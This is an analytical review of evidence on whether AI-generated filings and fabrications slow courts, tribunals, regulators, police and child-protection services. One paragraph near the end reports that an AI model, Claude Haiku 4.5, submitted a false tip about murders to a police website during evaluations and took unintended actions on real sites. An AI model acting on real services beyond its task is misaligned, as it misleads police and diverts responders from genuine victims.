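Hawaii's HOPE programme applied quick, predictable punishment to people on probation, who serve their sentences under supervision outside prison. Before HOPE, they could get up to a month's notice of a drug test. According to the National Institute of Justice, HOPE began with a judge warning them in open court that any violation would lead to an immediate but brief jail stay. Hawken and Kleiman (2009) evaluated the programme with 493 probationers who were especially likely to break the rules. They randomly assigned two-thirds to HOPE and followed both groups for a year. Kleiman had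 also developed the theory of enforcement swamping.

*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* reports large reductions in failed drug tests and missed appointments among HOPE probationers, and significantly fewer people arrested. HOPE probationers served more jail terms for breaking the rules, but the terms were shorter, so the total time was about the same. Over the year, courts sentenced them to an average of 138 days of incarceration, compared with 267 for the comparison group, according to the National Institute of Justice.

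A later trial at four other sites did not reproduce the main benefit. The National Institute of Justice reports that HOPE did not reduce arrests, probation revocations or new convictions. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018) concludes that HOPE worked as well as ordinary probation but no better, and that its median cost over six months was significantly higher. The findings were similar even though the sites ran ordinary probation in different ways, so an unusual comparison group is a less likely explanation. CrimeSolutions, a US government service that rates crime programmes, classes the replicated programme as ineffective.

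The evaluators warned against treating their trial as conclusive for every programme of this kind. Still, a randomised trial at four sites should be given more weight than one in a single state. Institutions should not expect a large fall in offending just because they punish the same people faster.

### Delay or certainty

HOPE made punishment faster and more certain at the same time, and added a clear warning. Even if it had succeeded everywhere, it could not have shown whether speed or certainty deters people.

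The Lima trial suggests that delay may weaken a threat. The six-week deadline made debtors considerably more likely to pay, while the 12-week promise had only a small effect. But the office had chosen the six-week group partly because its members seemed likely to pay, which the researchers tried to correct for in their model. People may also have doubted that the office would keep a more distant promise. Legal notices that the office seldom enforced worked about as well as the six-week deadline, which suggests that an official-looking threat can matter more than its enforcement.

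The case for certainty remains stronger, mainly because of the wider research that the National Institute of Justice summarises. A direct test of delay would hold the chance of punishment constant and vary only the wait. Researchers could adapt Agranov and Buyalskaya's card game to do this by collecting the fine immediately from some liars and six months later from others.

The two are harder to separate in real cases, because delay can reduce certainty. A bank may delete records and a witness may forget a conversation, so a fraudster whom the police could have identified in March may be untraceable by September.

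### Timing a response under attack

None of these experiments measured how long an institution took to respond during an AI-assisted attack. Kreps and Kriner counted replies to emails, and Chandra and colleagues measured detectors' accuracy. The Lima trial followed a working institution over several months, but the debtors were not using AI to obstruct it.

Researchers could run such a test safely in a simulated office, where trained caseworkers would handle realistic crime reports and half of the teams would also receive AI-written false ones. The researchers would mainly measure the time until each team's first effective action on a serious case, such as asking a bank to freeze an account. A third set of teams could face the same false reports with an AI triage tool to help them. Flooding a real police service with false reports would give more realistic results, but it would delay help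 for genuine victims.

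## Records of AI-assisted demand on courts, regulators and complaint bodies

Courts and public offices already receive a lot of AI-written text, and many publish figures on requests and waiting times. Victims and witnesses use many of these channels to report wrongdoing. Employment tribunals hear from whistleblowers who say their employers sacked them for speaking up. Regulators learn about dishonest firms from customers' complaints. Journalists use freedom-of-information requests to make public bodies release documents that can reveal misconduct by officials. If these channels become overloaded, wrongdoers may go undiscovered or unpunished for longer.

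### Eighty-four surges in demand

Schmitz and colleagues assembled the broadest collection of cases. They searched 12 countries, including Brazil, Estonia, Japan and the UK, for surges in demand linked to AI. In each country they covered the same 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax, courts and complaints to regulators. An AI model with web search proposed 2,288 services to examine, and a case entered the dataset only if it met three criteria:

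- AI could plausibly make the service easier to use in a specific way, for example by drafting a complaint that people can submit online.
- Official statements or another high-quality source showed a matching change in demand. Rising numbers alone were not enough.
- A government source, or a reputable outside source such as an established newspaper, had attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions passed, fewer than 4% of the services proposed. Officials attributed the surge in demand to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Nineteen cases involve courts and legal services, ten involve complaints to regulators and nine involve benefits.

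Schmitz and colleagues found that in 87% of cases, AI helped people produce legally sophisticated text cheaply. People nearly always handled the rest of the process themselves, and the study found no clear sign yet of AI agents working through official websites on their own. Requests became longer or more complicated in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 with both changes. Some letters to German social courts, which decide disputes over benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages. Several of those courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI.

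The dataset records where people have noticed AI, which may differ from where AI has had the most effect. A clerk can often recognise a long letter written by a chatbot, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or a chatbot filled it in. Only 25 of the cases include figures on volume, and some of those series start rising before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. AI models did most of the research, and a single author made the final decision on each case.

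Schmitz and colleagues argue that AI is probably raising demand for at least some services, because otherwise officials in many countries would have to have made the same mistake independently. This argument is only partly convincing, because officials in different countries read similar news about AI, and those with long backlogs may be more comfortable blaming chatbots than their own staffing.

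### Honest users, cheats and campaigns

Most of the 84 cases involve ordinary people acting in good faith. Some involve individual cheats, such as applicants in Brazil who used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits. A few involve organised campaigns, notably mass requests for official information and mass challenges to voters' registrations in the United States. Schmitz and colleagues do not count these groups separately, so their data cannot show how much of the flooding is adversarial.

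Delay helps some antisocial actors but not others. Someone who submits a fake medical certificate wants the benefits office to approve it quickly, and slows down honest applicants only as a side effect, whereas a campaign to disable an election office gains from the delay itself.

So far the damage looks moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff, requests for bigger budgets and calls to relax officials' legal duty to respond. They judge the strain to be modest compared with that from earlier mass-comment campaigns, and conclude that their evidence does not suggest a severe operational risk to governments. The more serious cases include objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, claims in German social courts, and civil claims in the UK and South Korea. Requests to these services can win the sender money or oblige officials to act, and the difficulty of legal writing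 used to limit how many people made them.

Honest use of AI seems less likely to cause a surge in crime reports than in court claims. Victims seldom gain anything by reporting a crime, except perhaps a bank refund, and they don't need legal language to tell the police about a theft. AI therefore removes a smaller barrier for them than for people going to court.

### Plaintiffs without lawyers in US federal courts

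*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil cases from US federal courts between 2008 and 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards. By the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year, the share was 22.30%. It grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about three points a year after it.

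The courts' total intake rose by only 2.9%. Self-represented cases rose from an average of 4,152 per quarter to 6,423, but cases with lawyers fell slightly. Any extra strain would have to come mainly from self-represented cases needing more of a court's time, which Cohen-Sasson did not measure.

Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Self-represented plaintiffs had filed all of them, in two categories where such cases had increased sharply. Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features common in AI-generated prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote this way before chatbots existed, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of complaints that had scored high in earlier years. The remaining increase was 13.9% of freely written complaints but only 4.3% of those on standard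 court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

Visible AI drafting is too rare to explain the whole rise in self-represented cases. About 35% of these cases in an average quarter after ChatGPT's release were above the earlier level, but the net share of complaints with signs of AI was 9.8% across both kinds of complaint. The comparison is rough because the percentages cover different sets of cases. Either a lot of AI help leaves no sign in the text, as when a plaintiff asks a chatbot how to sue and then writes the complaint alone, or something else is also bringing people to court.

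Complaints with signs of AI cited more law but were dismissed more often. Among freely written complaints in finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with signs of AI and 53.6% of the others. They also ended 48% of the cases with signs of AI before the defendant had formally answered, compared with 39% of the others. Plaintiffs whose complaints showed signs of AI were no more likely to win. Early dismissal limits the work that a weak case creates, but someone at the court still has to read the complaint.

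Vexatious litigants do not seem to be the main source of these complaints. People whose names had not appeared in the sample before filed 79.4% of the AI-flagged complaints, compared with 70.2% of the rest. If a few vexatious litigants had filed most of the AI-flagged complaints, first-time names should have been less common in that group.

### Employment claims in Britain

British employment tribunals, which hear claims about unfair dismissal, discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers, have a severe backlog. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), they received about 14,000 individual claims between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. They completed 6,100, which was 6% fewer. A record 70,000 claims were open at the end of June, though the count may be about 3% too high. At that pace, clearing them would take

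70,000 ÷ 6,100 ≈ 11.5 quarters,

or nearly three years.

The percentages imply that a year earlier the tribunals were receiving around 10,900 claims a quarter and completing around 6,500, so the backlog was already growing by about 4,400 a quarter, compared with 7,900 by mid-2026. Even if AI caused the entire increase in claims over that year, which nobody has shown, the backlog would still have grown without AI.

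Employment Tribunals' *54th Meeting of National User Group* (2025) records other pressures. Discrimination and whistleblowing claims, which take longer to hear, had grown from about 30% of new claims 10 to 15 years earlier to 60%, though much of that shift probably happened before chatbots. Officials also expected new employment law to bring 20% more claims. The tribunals were trying to fill 36 full-time judges' posts, but didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026), a law firm's summary of the March 2026 meeting, reports that they filled only 25.5. A five-day hearing in south London would probably have to wait until 2029.

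At the same March meeting, Judge Barry Clarke, president of the tribunals in England and Wales, said judges thought AI might be making claims more complex, but he called this view anecdotal. He saw no obvious explanation for the rise in the number of claims, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). Judge Susan Walker, the Scottish president, described a high volume of correspondence from people who mostly had no lawyer and often used AI. Counts of new claims don't include this correspondence, so AI could be straining the tribunals in a way that isn't measured.

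Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* attributes the whole annual rise to AI in its headline, but the judges it quotes linked AI only to complicated claims, inflated demands for compensation and certain types of application. An employment lawyer in the same article says that the delays predate generative AI and that the system has lacked resources for years. The government has not formally assessed AI's effect on the number of claims, according to *Employment Tribunals Service* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by the minister Baroness Levitt.

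### Judicial review and its competing explanations

A similar dispute concerns judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. In June 2026 Mr Justice Chamberlain, who is in charge of the Administrative Court in England and Wales, told a meeting of the court's users that claims had risen significantly. He suspected that people without lawyers were using AI to help file them.

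*Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) cites official figures showing 2,630 applications for judicial review in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the annual total would be 5,260, up from 3,647 in 2025. The paper gives the increase as 36%, but its counts imply 44%.

Guy and Tomlinson also give reasons for caution. The rise looks less dramatic compared with the mid-2010s, and civil applications regularly exceeded 2,000 a year in the 1990s and 2000s, long before chatbots. Guy and Tomlinson would also have expected AI to affect ordinary complaints more than judicial review, because complaints often cost little or nothing to make. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public bodies, also report growing demand and warn that sudden rises can lengthen waits and reduce confidence in the system.

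Government policy had also put pressure on the same court. Minutes from the Administrative Court (2026) describe considerable strain since September 2025 from urgent challenges by people facing removal to France. But these cases cannot explain the whole rise in applications. In the second quarter of 2026, immigration and asylum applications rose 28% from a year earlier, while other civil applications, such as housing and planning disputes, rose 52%, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (2026).

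Guy and Tomlinson suggest looking at the permission stage, where judges filter out weak claims. If AI is producing more claims without merit, the share that judges refuse should rise. That change would take time to appear. The second-quarter figures include about 1,300 new applications but only 53 grants of permission and 130 refusals, so most of the new claims had not yet reached a permission decision. A higher refusal rate would not prove that AI was responsible, because any growth in claims from people without legal advice could have the same effect.

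### Telling AI apart from other causes

Different causes should leave different patterns in an institution's records.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff | Completed cases fall, whatever happens to new ones | Unfilled judges' posts in London |
| A change in policy | One type of case jumps after a known date | Challenges to removals to France |
| A weaker economy | More claims about lost jobs and debts, with and without lawyers | A wave of redundancies |
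| Easier drafting with AI | More and longer filings by people without lawyers, especially where they can write freely | US self-represented plaintiffs |

The US federal data fit the AI pattern fairly well, since cases with lawyers did not rise and the signs of AI were stronger in freely written complaints. But rising lawyers' fees could also push people to sue without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson makes no causal claim, and proposes surveying and interviewing litigants about how they use AI. A court could ask a random sample of litigants whether they had used a chatbot and whether they would have filed without it. The second question matters more, because someone who would have sued anyway adds no extra case. Schmitz and colleagues also suggest studying data on how people use AI agents. They cite research that classified about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini as help with government.

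Longer waiting times are weak evidence that AI is increasing demand. In the UK's immigration tribunal, new appeals fell by 21% in the year to spring 2026, but the average time to clear one rose by 13 weeks to 65 weeks. Appeals had increased steeply from late 2023 as the Home Office worked through old asylum claims, and the tribunal was probably still clearing those appeals.

*Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026) points out that a surge in cases can also be a good sign, because it may mean people find it easier to get justice. Appeals over benefits rose by 55% in the year to spring 2026, to 46,000 a quarter, according to the *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. Tribunals found for the claimant in 60% of the cases they decided at a hearing, the same share as a year before. If AI contributed to the rise, it may have helped people to challenge bad decisions.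 It is too early to be sure, because cases took an average of 37 weeks to end, so many of these decisions concern appeals made before the sharpest increase.

### Whether wrongdoers gain time

The evidence that paperwork has increased is much stronger than the evidence that action against wrongdoers has slowed. Schmitz and colleagues recorded volumes and backlogs where they could, but not how long offenders remained free to cause harm. Cohen-Sasson's outcome data show the stage at which a case ended, but not how long it took.

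Employment tribunals come closest to providing evidence that AI-assisted demand slows institutions' response to antisocial actors. The average claim took 59.6 weeks to complete in April 2026, almost three months longer than a year earlier, according to an insurer's analysis in Legal Futures' *Employment Tribunal backlogs hit new highs as receipts rise and disposals fall*. A manager who harasses staff might therefore face a judgment almost three months later than before. But nobody has separated the delay caused by AI from the delay caused by a shortage of judges. Also, a dismissed worker no longer works under the manager, and an employer can act against the manager without waiting for a tribunal.

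Whistleblowers may have more to lose. A worker who says an employer sacked them for exposing wrongdoing can apply for interim relief, an urgent order that can restore the job or continue their wages until the full hearing. The tribunal presidents said that there used to be about 20 applications a year and that most offices now receive about that many each month. Scottish Legal News reports this as a more than 100-fold rise, but the Law Gazette gives the new figure as about 20 a month for the whole of Britain, which would be a 12-fold rise. The increase is mainly in whistleblowing cases, and the presidents think AI is a likely cause.

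Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026) is joint guidance issued in response to a rise in these applications. Hearings now take place by video and last no more than three hours by default, including an hour for the judge to read the papers, as Mondaq's *The rising trend of interim relief applications* explains. Twenty full-length hearings a month would still take up 60 hours of judges' time in a single office. Those hours have to come from other cases, and a whistleblower with strong evidence has to compete with many applicants who may have little. These figures don't show whether such whistleblowers now wait longer.

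Even a long wait for a tribunal would affect the original wrongdoing only indirectly. If a nurse loses her job after reporting that a clinic is billing for treatments it never gave, the tribunal would decide whether the dismissal was lawful, while the police or a regulator would investigate the billing. The delay could still protect dishonest employers by discouraging other staff from speaking up.

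AI may also speed up some responses by helping people write reports they would otherwise never have written. A chatbot that helped a few more fraud victims come forward and describe clearly what happened could give investigators evidence sooner, even though it would also give them more reports to process.

### Remedies and who loses access

In 56% of the 84 cases, governments responded explicitly to the surge, often with a small measure such as guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues identify three broader types of response.

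| Response | Cases | Example | Who could lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for officials | 21 | Software to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil | Genuine applicants whom the software wrongly flags |
| Friction | 14 | Blocking comments from certain internet addresses in Japan | People who cannot pay, lack digital skills or share a blocked connection |
| Redesign | 13 | A service for checking that case numbers are real in South Korea | People whose problem does not fit the new procedure |

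The friction count combines fees, access limits and other barriers, so it does not show how often governments used each one. Schmitz and colleagues write that the responses appear effective, but they did not measure the results.

#### Fees

Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests after receiving many AI-generated ones. Fees deter poor people most, and many countries forbid them for welfare applications. British employment tribunals charge no fees, and losing parties rarely have to pay the other side's costs, so the tribunals may be more exposed to AI-assisted claims. But someone who has just lost their wages would struggle to pay a fee.

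A modest fee may not stop a surge in filings. US federal courts already charge plaintiffs to file a case, although those who cannot afford the fee can ask for a waiver. Cohen-Sasson reports that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% afterwards. Applying these percentages to the quarterly averages gives a rise of about 72% in filings without a waiver and about 31% in filings with one. Most of the growth therefore came from people whom the fee did not deter.

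Fees can still stop people from getting a hearing. Of the appeals the UK's immigration tribunal completed between April and June 2026, 17% were closed because the appellant had not paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier. The statistics do not show how many of those appellants had a good case.

#### Limits and identity checks

A limit on requests per person works only if the service can identify who is sending them. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend building digital identity into the most exposed services, so that software can enforce the limit and bad-faith users find it harder to pose as many people. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though the quality varies widely. Puzzles meant to check that a visitor is human are a weaker barrier, because AI can now solve many of them. Identity checks would be risky for tip lines on organised crime or police corruption,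 since some witnesses will speak only if they can stay anonymous.

*Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) reports that Lord Justice Birss, the incoming head of civil justice in England and Wales, has suggested a strict page limit for people who present their own case. The interim relief guidance similarly lets tribunals restrict how many documents they will consider. AI users would easily meet a page limit, because a chatbot can shorten a document as quickly as it can lengthen one. People who write without help might find it harder and could leave out their most important fact.

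#### Batch dismissal

Authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed some consultation responses in batches. Batch dismissal is defensible when officials only need to know which arguments people have made, because a thousand copies of a comment contain the same arguments as one. It is much less suitable for courts, where each claimant is usually entitled to a decision. It would also be dangerous for crime reports, because a real victim may have used the same chatbot as a hoaxer and produced similar wording.

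#### AI tools and extra capacity

AI tools can save staff a lot of reading. According to EconoTimes, the UK's technology department says its Consult tool saved 2,418 staff hours across three public consultations. But sorting comments is easier than deciding a disputed dismissal, and the law in many places restricts automated decisions by government.

Settling cases earlier can free up judges without excluding anyone. The judge who leads on mediation in the employment tribunals in England and Wales reported that 72% of judicial mediations succeeded, saving more than 3,000 hearing days. The tribunals had trained another 40 judges to mediate. Clearing 70,000 claims would take far more than this, but a settlement also gives the worker an answer years before a hearing might.

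Larger changes, such as new computer systems and shared identity registers, can take years, so Schmitz and colleagues expect unprepared governments to fall back on making services harder to apply for. They recommend checking now which services have relied on the difficulty of applying to keep demand down. Services that take reports of fraud or abuse are worth checking early, because they are the least suited to making access harder.

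## Interviews and cases from police and child-protection work

Researchers have mostly had to ask police and child-protection staff how much time fabricated images and tips take up, because their teams publish far less about this than courts and complaint bodies publish about caseloads and waiting times. Staff can describe problems that no statistic covers. They may also blame AI for growth in their workload that has other causes, so their accounts are worth comparing with records and individual cases.

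### What trust and safety workers say

Trust and safety workers protect people from abuse, fraud and other harm online. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes five workshops with 43 experts in this work, held between March 2024 and January 2025. Each six-hour workshop covered one field: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism. The participants came from 15 countries and from industry, civil society and academia, and some brought a law enforcement perspective.

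Experts in every field said that attackers were using AI to produce harmful material faster and in larger amounts. One member of the hate and harassment group said that AI cost much less than a troll farm, a business that pays people to post under false names. Moderation had never had enough time or money, and now it "just got so much harder". A child-safety expert said that the volume of reports and content to assess sometimes grew by "a couple of hundred percent" in a year, while resources stagnated.

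Growth on that scale can have causes other than AI. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records a 158% rise in reports of online enticement and a 323% rise in reports of child sex trafficking. It links both increases to a 2024 law that requires platforms to report these offences.

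AI weakens hash matching, a tool that saves content reviewers a lot of work. Platforms share lists of hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise a known abuse image or terrorist video without anyone looking at it. A newly generated image isn't on those lists, so a person or a less reliable program has to judge it. Extremists also use AI to make memes, cartoons and landscapes with half-hidden symbols, which moderators struggle to tell apart from jokes and harmless pictures.

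The law can also slow the response. One participant had helped a man whom criminals were blackmailing with an AI-generated image of him. The image was legal in the country that hosted it, and it could be removed only because it broke the platform's own rules. Another participant doubted that platforms would respond as quickly to ordinary victims as they would to Taylor Swift.

A scam expert expected people who had never committed fraud to try it because AI made it easy. The same number of investigators would then face more offenders, which is what leads to the tipping point in the swamping model.

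This evidence does not show how much slower responses have become, because the participants gave their impressions and nobody timed cases with and without AI. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which also hosted the workshops, and the researchers found some participants through personal connections. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the workshops' design may have influenced what people said, and that one group per field cannot represent everyone in it. The participants were also judging much weaker AI than offenders can use now.

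The same experts were hopeful about AI as a defence. They wanted it to judge posts in languages that no available moderator could read, help trace scams through networks of messages and payments, and sort images first so that staff would be spared the worst ones. One imagined a chatbot that would guide harassment victims through each platform's reporting process.

Most of these uses were still hopes. The researchers had asked participants to write an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which AI reduced harm in their field, which partly explains the optimism. Some participants also had doubts. One feared that managers would see cheap software removing obvious hate speech and dismiss the human moderators, who understood coded insults. Another pointed out that moderators learn from easy cases.

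### Violent extremists in mid-2025

*Malicious Use of AI and the Race to Respond* (Blasiak, 2025) draws on a workshop in Newcastle upon Tyne on 30 June 2025, where regulators, police, UN-linked advisers, people with ties to large technology companies and civil society representatives discussed extremists' misuse of AI. It concludes that most of this misuse was still exploratory. Extremists had used AI to translate manifestos, make propaganda images and disguise content from moderators, and they were trying out chatbots that might radicalise people. Organised criminals had gone further and used AI at every stage of some operations.

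Blasiak suggests that ideology may have held extremists back from using AI, and expects this effect to weaken as their beliefs become more fluid. His assessment is more than a year old and is based on discussion and earlier research rather than a count of cases. Participants in Kelley and colleagues' extremism workshop said that recruitment chatbots already existed, which is consistent with a period of experimentation.

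Much of the slowness Blasiak describes comes from the responding institutions. Regulators, platforms and police have separate mandates, keep secrets from each other and tend to coordinate only after a major incident. Fast action can also conflict with people's rights. France's constitutional court, for example, struck down a law with strict deadlines for removing content because it restricted those rights too much.

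### A search for a child who does not exist

Child-protection practitioners explain most clearly how a fabrication could delay help. When a platform finds an abuse image and reports it to NCMEC, software first compares the image's hash with those of known images. If one matches, staff have probably seen the image before and can spend their time on newer material.

An AI-generated image usually matches no known image, so it looks like evidence of recent abuse of an unidentified child, the kind of case the system is meant to prioritize. An analyst estimates the child's age and labels what the image shows. If the report includes a location, NCMEC refers it to police there, who look for clues to the child's identity and location. When the whole image is synthetic, police can't find a child by tracing the face or the room, but they may spend time on both before they learn this.

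The opposite mistake is worse, because investigators who wrongly decide that a real photograph is synthetic may stop looking for a child who is still in danger. Offenders can also use AI to edit real photographs. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, warn that these edits can obscure where a photograph came from and hide details that would have helped to identify a victim.

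Police who correctly determine that AI made an image still need to investigate, because the image may depict a real child. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that investigators identified more than 275 direct victims of such material in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

AI-generated abuse images are getting harder to tell from real ones. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed. Its analysts can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). They can't use this method when they don't know the victim, and automatic detectors perform much worse on real-world material than in standard tests.

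The IWF writes that sorting synthetic from real images takes significant time and delays help for children in immediate danger. It cites an anti-trafficking charity for the delay and gives no figure for the hours lost. Ó Ciardha and colleagues include the extra work for investigators in a list of "known and potential harms" that draws largely on reports from industry and civil society. The mechanism is convincing, and people who do the work believe in it, but the size of the effect is unknown.

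### What 1.5 million AI reports contained

NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's own breakdown shows that the 2025 increase does not reflect a comparable rise in AI-generated abuse.

| What the 2025 report concerned | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Material that Amazon found in AI training data | 1,100,000 |
| Material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
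| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to classify | 133,000 |

According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon's reports concerned copies of known abuse images that it had found by scanning its AI training data, not AI-generated images. The Washington Times (2026) reports that none of these reports included a location or a suspect, and that NCMEC told a US senator that police could act on none of them. Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

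The surge surprised specialists. Amazon and its subsidiaries had made only 64,195 reports of any kind in 2024, and in The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), the head of the CyberTipline called the new volume "an outlier". Figures for the first half of 2025 had already misled the public. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* calculates that nearly 80% of the AI-related reports in that period involved no AI-generated abuse material.

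These reports added to the load on an investigative channel even though the sender had not misused AI. Each probably took little staff time, since software can recognise copies of known images, but the reports made the real trend harder to see.

About 182,000 reports fall into the three categories in which users generated, possessed or tried to make AI abuse material, or applied AI to an abuse file. They make up less than 1% of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received in 2025. That is still a lot of reports for investigators, though many may describe attempts that a company blocked. The 133,000 vague reports could involve many more offenders or hardly any.

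Missing information seems to be a bigger obstacle for police than synthetic images. NCMEC could not work out where the offence had happened in more than 10% of the reports from technology companies, and Amazon submitted roughly half of the reports with this problem. The problem extends well beyond AI. Hughes and Dinzeo (2026) report in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* that state officials described many of Meta's tips as "trash", while a Meta executive blamed federal reporting law for the excess tips. Neither account is neutral, because both sides were trying to win a case.

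Some of these problems can be fixed. NCMEC received significantly better reports from Amazon's AI services and from xAI in the first months of 2026. Platforms could also flag more of the images they believe are AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025 they flagged just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. Those 158,000 were a small share of the files the staff labelled, which numbered 14.6 million in 2025 alone.

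### Confirmed images and children's own reports

The IWF's figures are much smaller than NCMEC's because they count items its analysts have examined and confirmed. In 2025 it confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. The 2026 figure leaves out videos, so it isn't comparable with the total of 8,029.

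These counts have errors in both directions. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or its metadata (the technical information stored with a file) indicates this, so they probably miss some. One person can also produce a large set of images of the same child, as the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out, so the number of children may be much lower than the number of images. The IWF searches for material as well as receiving reports, so its totals depend partly on where it looks. AI material was still a small share of what it handled in 2025.

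Children's own reports are rising too. In the first half of 2026, Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received 420 reports involving sexual images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE cautions in *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

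When a pupil makes an AI-generated sexual image of a classmate, the school may have to respond before the police do. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* draws on interviews with 52 people, including teachers, police, platform staff and victims. According to Pfefferkorn's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the interviews took place between mid-2024 and early 2025. The Stanford report finds that schools generally do not warn pupils about "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and that some schools mishandled an incident. A school without a plan can lose days over a single image, so these delays can occur even when there are few images.

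NCMEC also reports that platforms took an average of 2.6 days in 2025 to remove images and videos after it notified them. The average does not separate AI-generated material from the rest, so it cannot show whether such material slows removal.

### Hoaxes that reached responders

In a few cases, fabrications have diverted people from more useful work. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster appeared on social media. BBC News reported that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains at about 12.30 a.m., inspected the bridge, and fully reopened the line at about 2 a.m. The bridge was sound, and the picture, which was probably AI-generated, had delayed 32 trains.

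Two months earlier, police in the US and Britain had warned about a prank in which children sent their parents an AI-generated picture of a stranger inside the family home. Some parents called the police. Police in Salem, Massachusetts, said officers treat such a call as a burglary in progress, which wastes their time and could get someone hurt. The warnings gave no total for the hours lost.

Hoax calls can do more damage than either of these and need little technology. In February 2025 a US court sentenced Alan Filion, a teenager from California, to four years in prison. He had made more than 375 hoax calls and threats, many of them meant to send armed police to a school, place of worship or home. In 2023 the news site Motherboard had reported that a hoax service used a computer-generated voice, and reporters later connected the service to Filion. The voice helped hide the caller but did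 not need to imitate anyone. Police responded because they could not safely ignore a report of a shooting.

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. This was an accident rather than misuse, since nobody had set out to mislead the police. Anthropic disclosed it in October, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The tip was labeled as spam, so detectives probably spent little or no time on it. But detecting and reporting it took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported. If the tip had looked credible, detectives could have followed it for all of that time. Someone who submitted a false tip on purpose would have no reason to tell the police.

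In another case, police from 19 countries acted in February 2025 against a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse material. They identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. The IWF quotes Europol, the EU's police agency, as saying that the lack of national laws on such material made the work "exceptionally challenging". Offenders could also claim that genuine evidence of abuse is synthetic, but the IWF considers such defences limited so far.

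These cases are weak evidence of how often AI diverts responders. They became public because someone discovered the fabrication. A false tip that is still misleading detectives would not appear in the news, nor would most fakes that a dispatcher dismissed in a minute. Police also have reasons to publicise pranks, since a warning may discourage the next one. The cases do show that a fabricated image can trigger a real response, and that checking one took about an hour and a half in Lancaster.

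### Investigators' own tools

The clearest measured benefit for child-protection staff comes from software that predates generative AI. Technology companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 48% were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 28% were unique. Software that recognises copies can therefore spare staff from viewing about half of the images and nearly three-quarters of the videos. In 2023, one viral meme led to NCMEC's first day with a million reports. Kelley and colleagues write that the volume was manageable only because software grouped the reports automatically.

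Both methods work because offenders and ordinary users share the same files repeatedly. The software would find far fewer matches among a million different AI-generated images. This has not happened, but it is a more specific worry than a general rise in volume, because investigators already rely on matching to reduce their workload and would lose that help.

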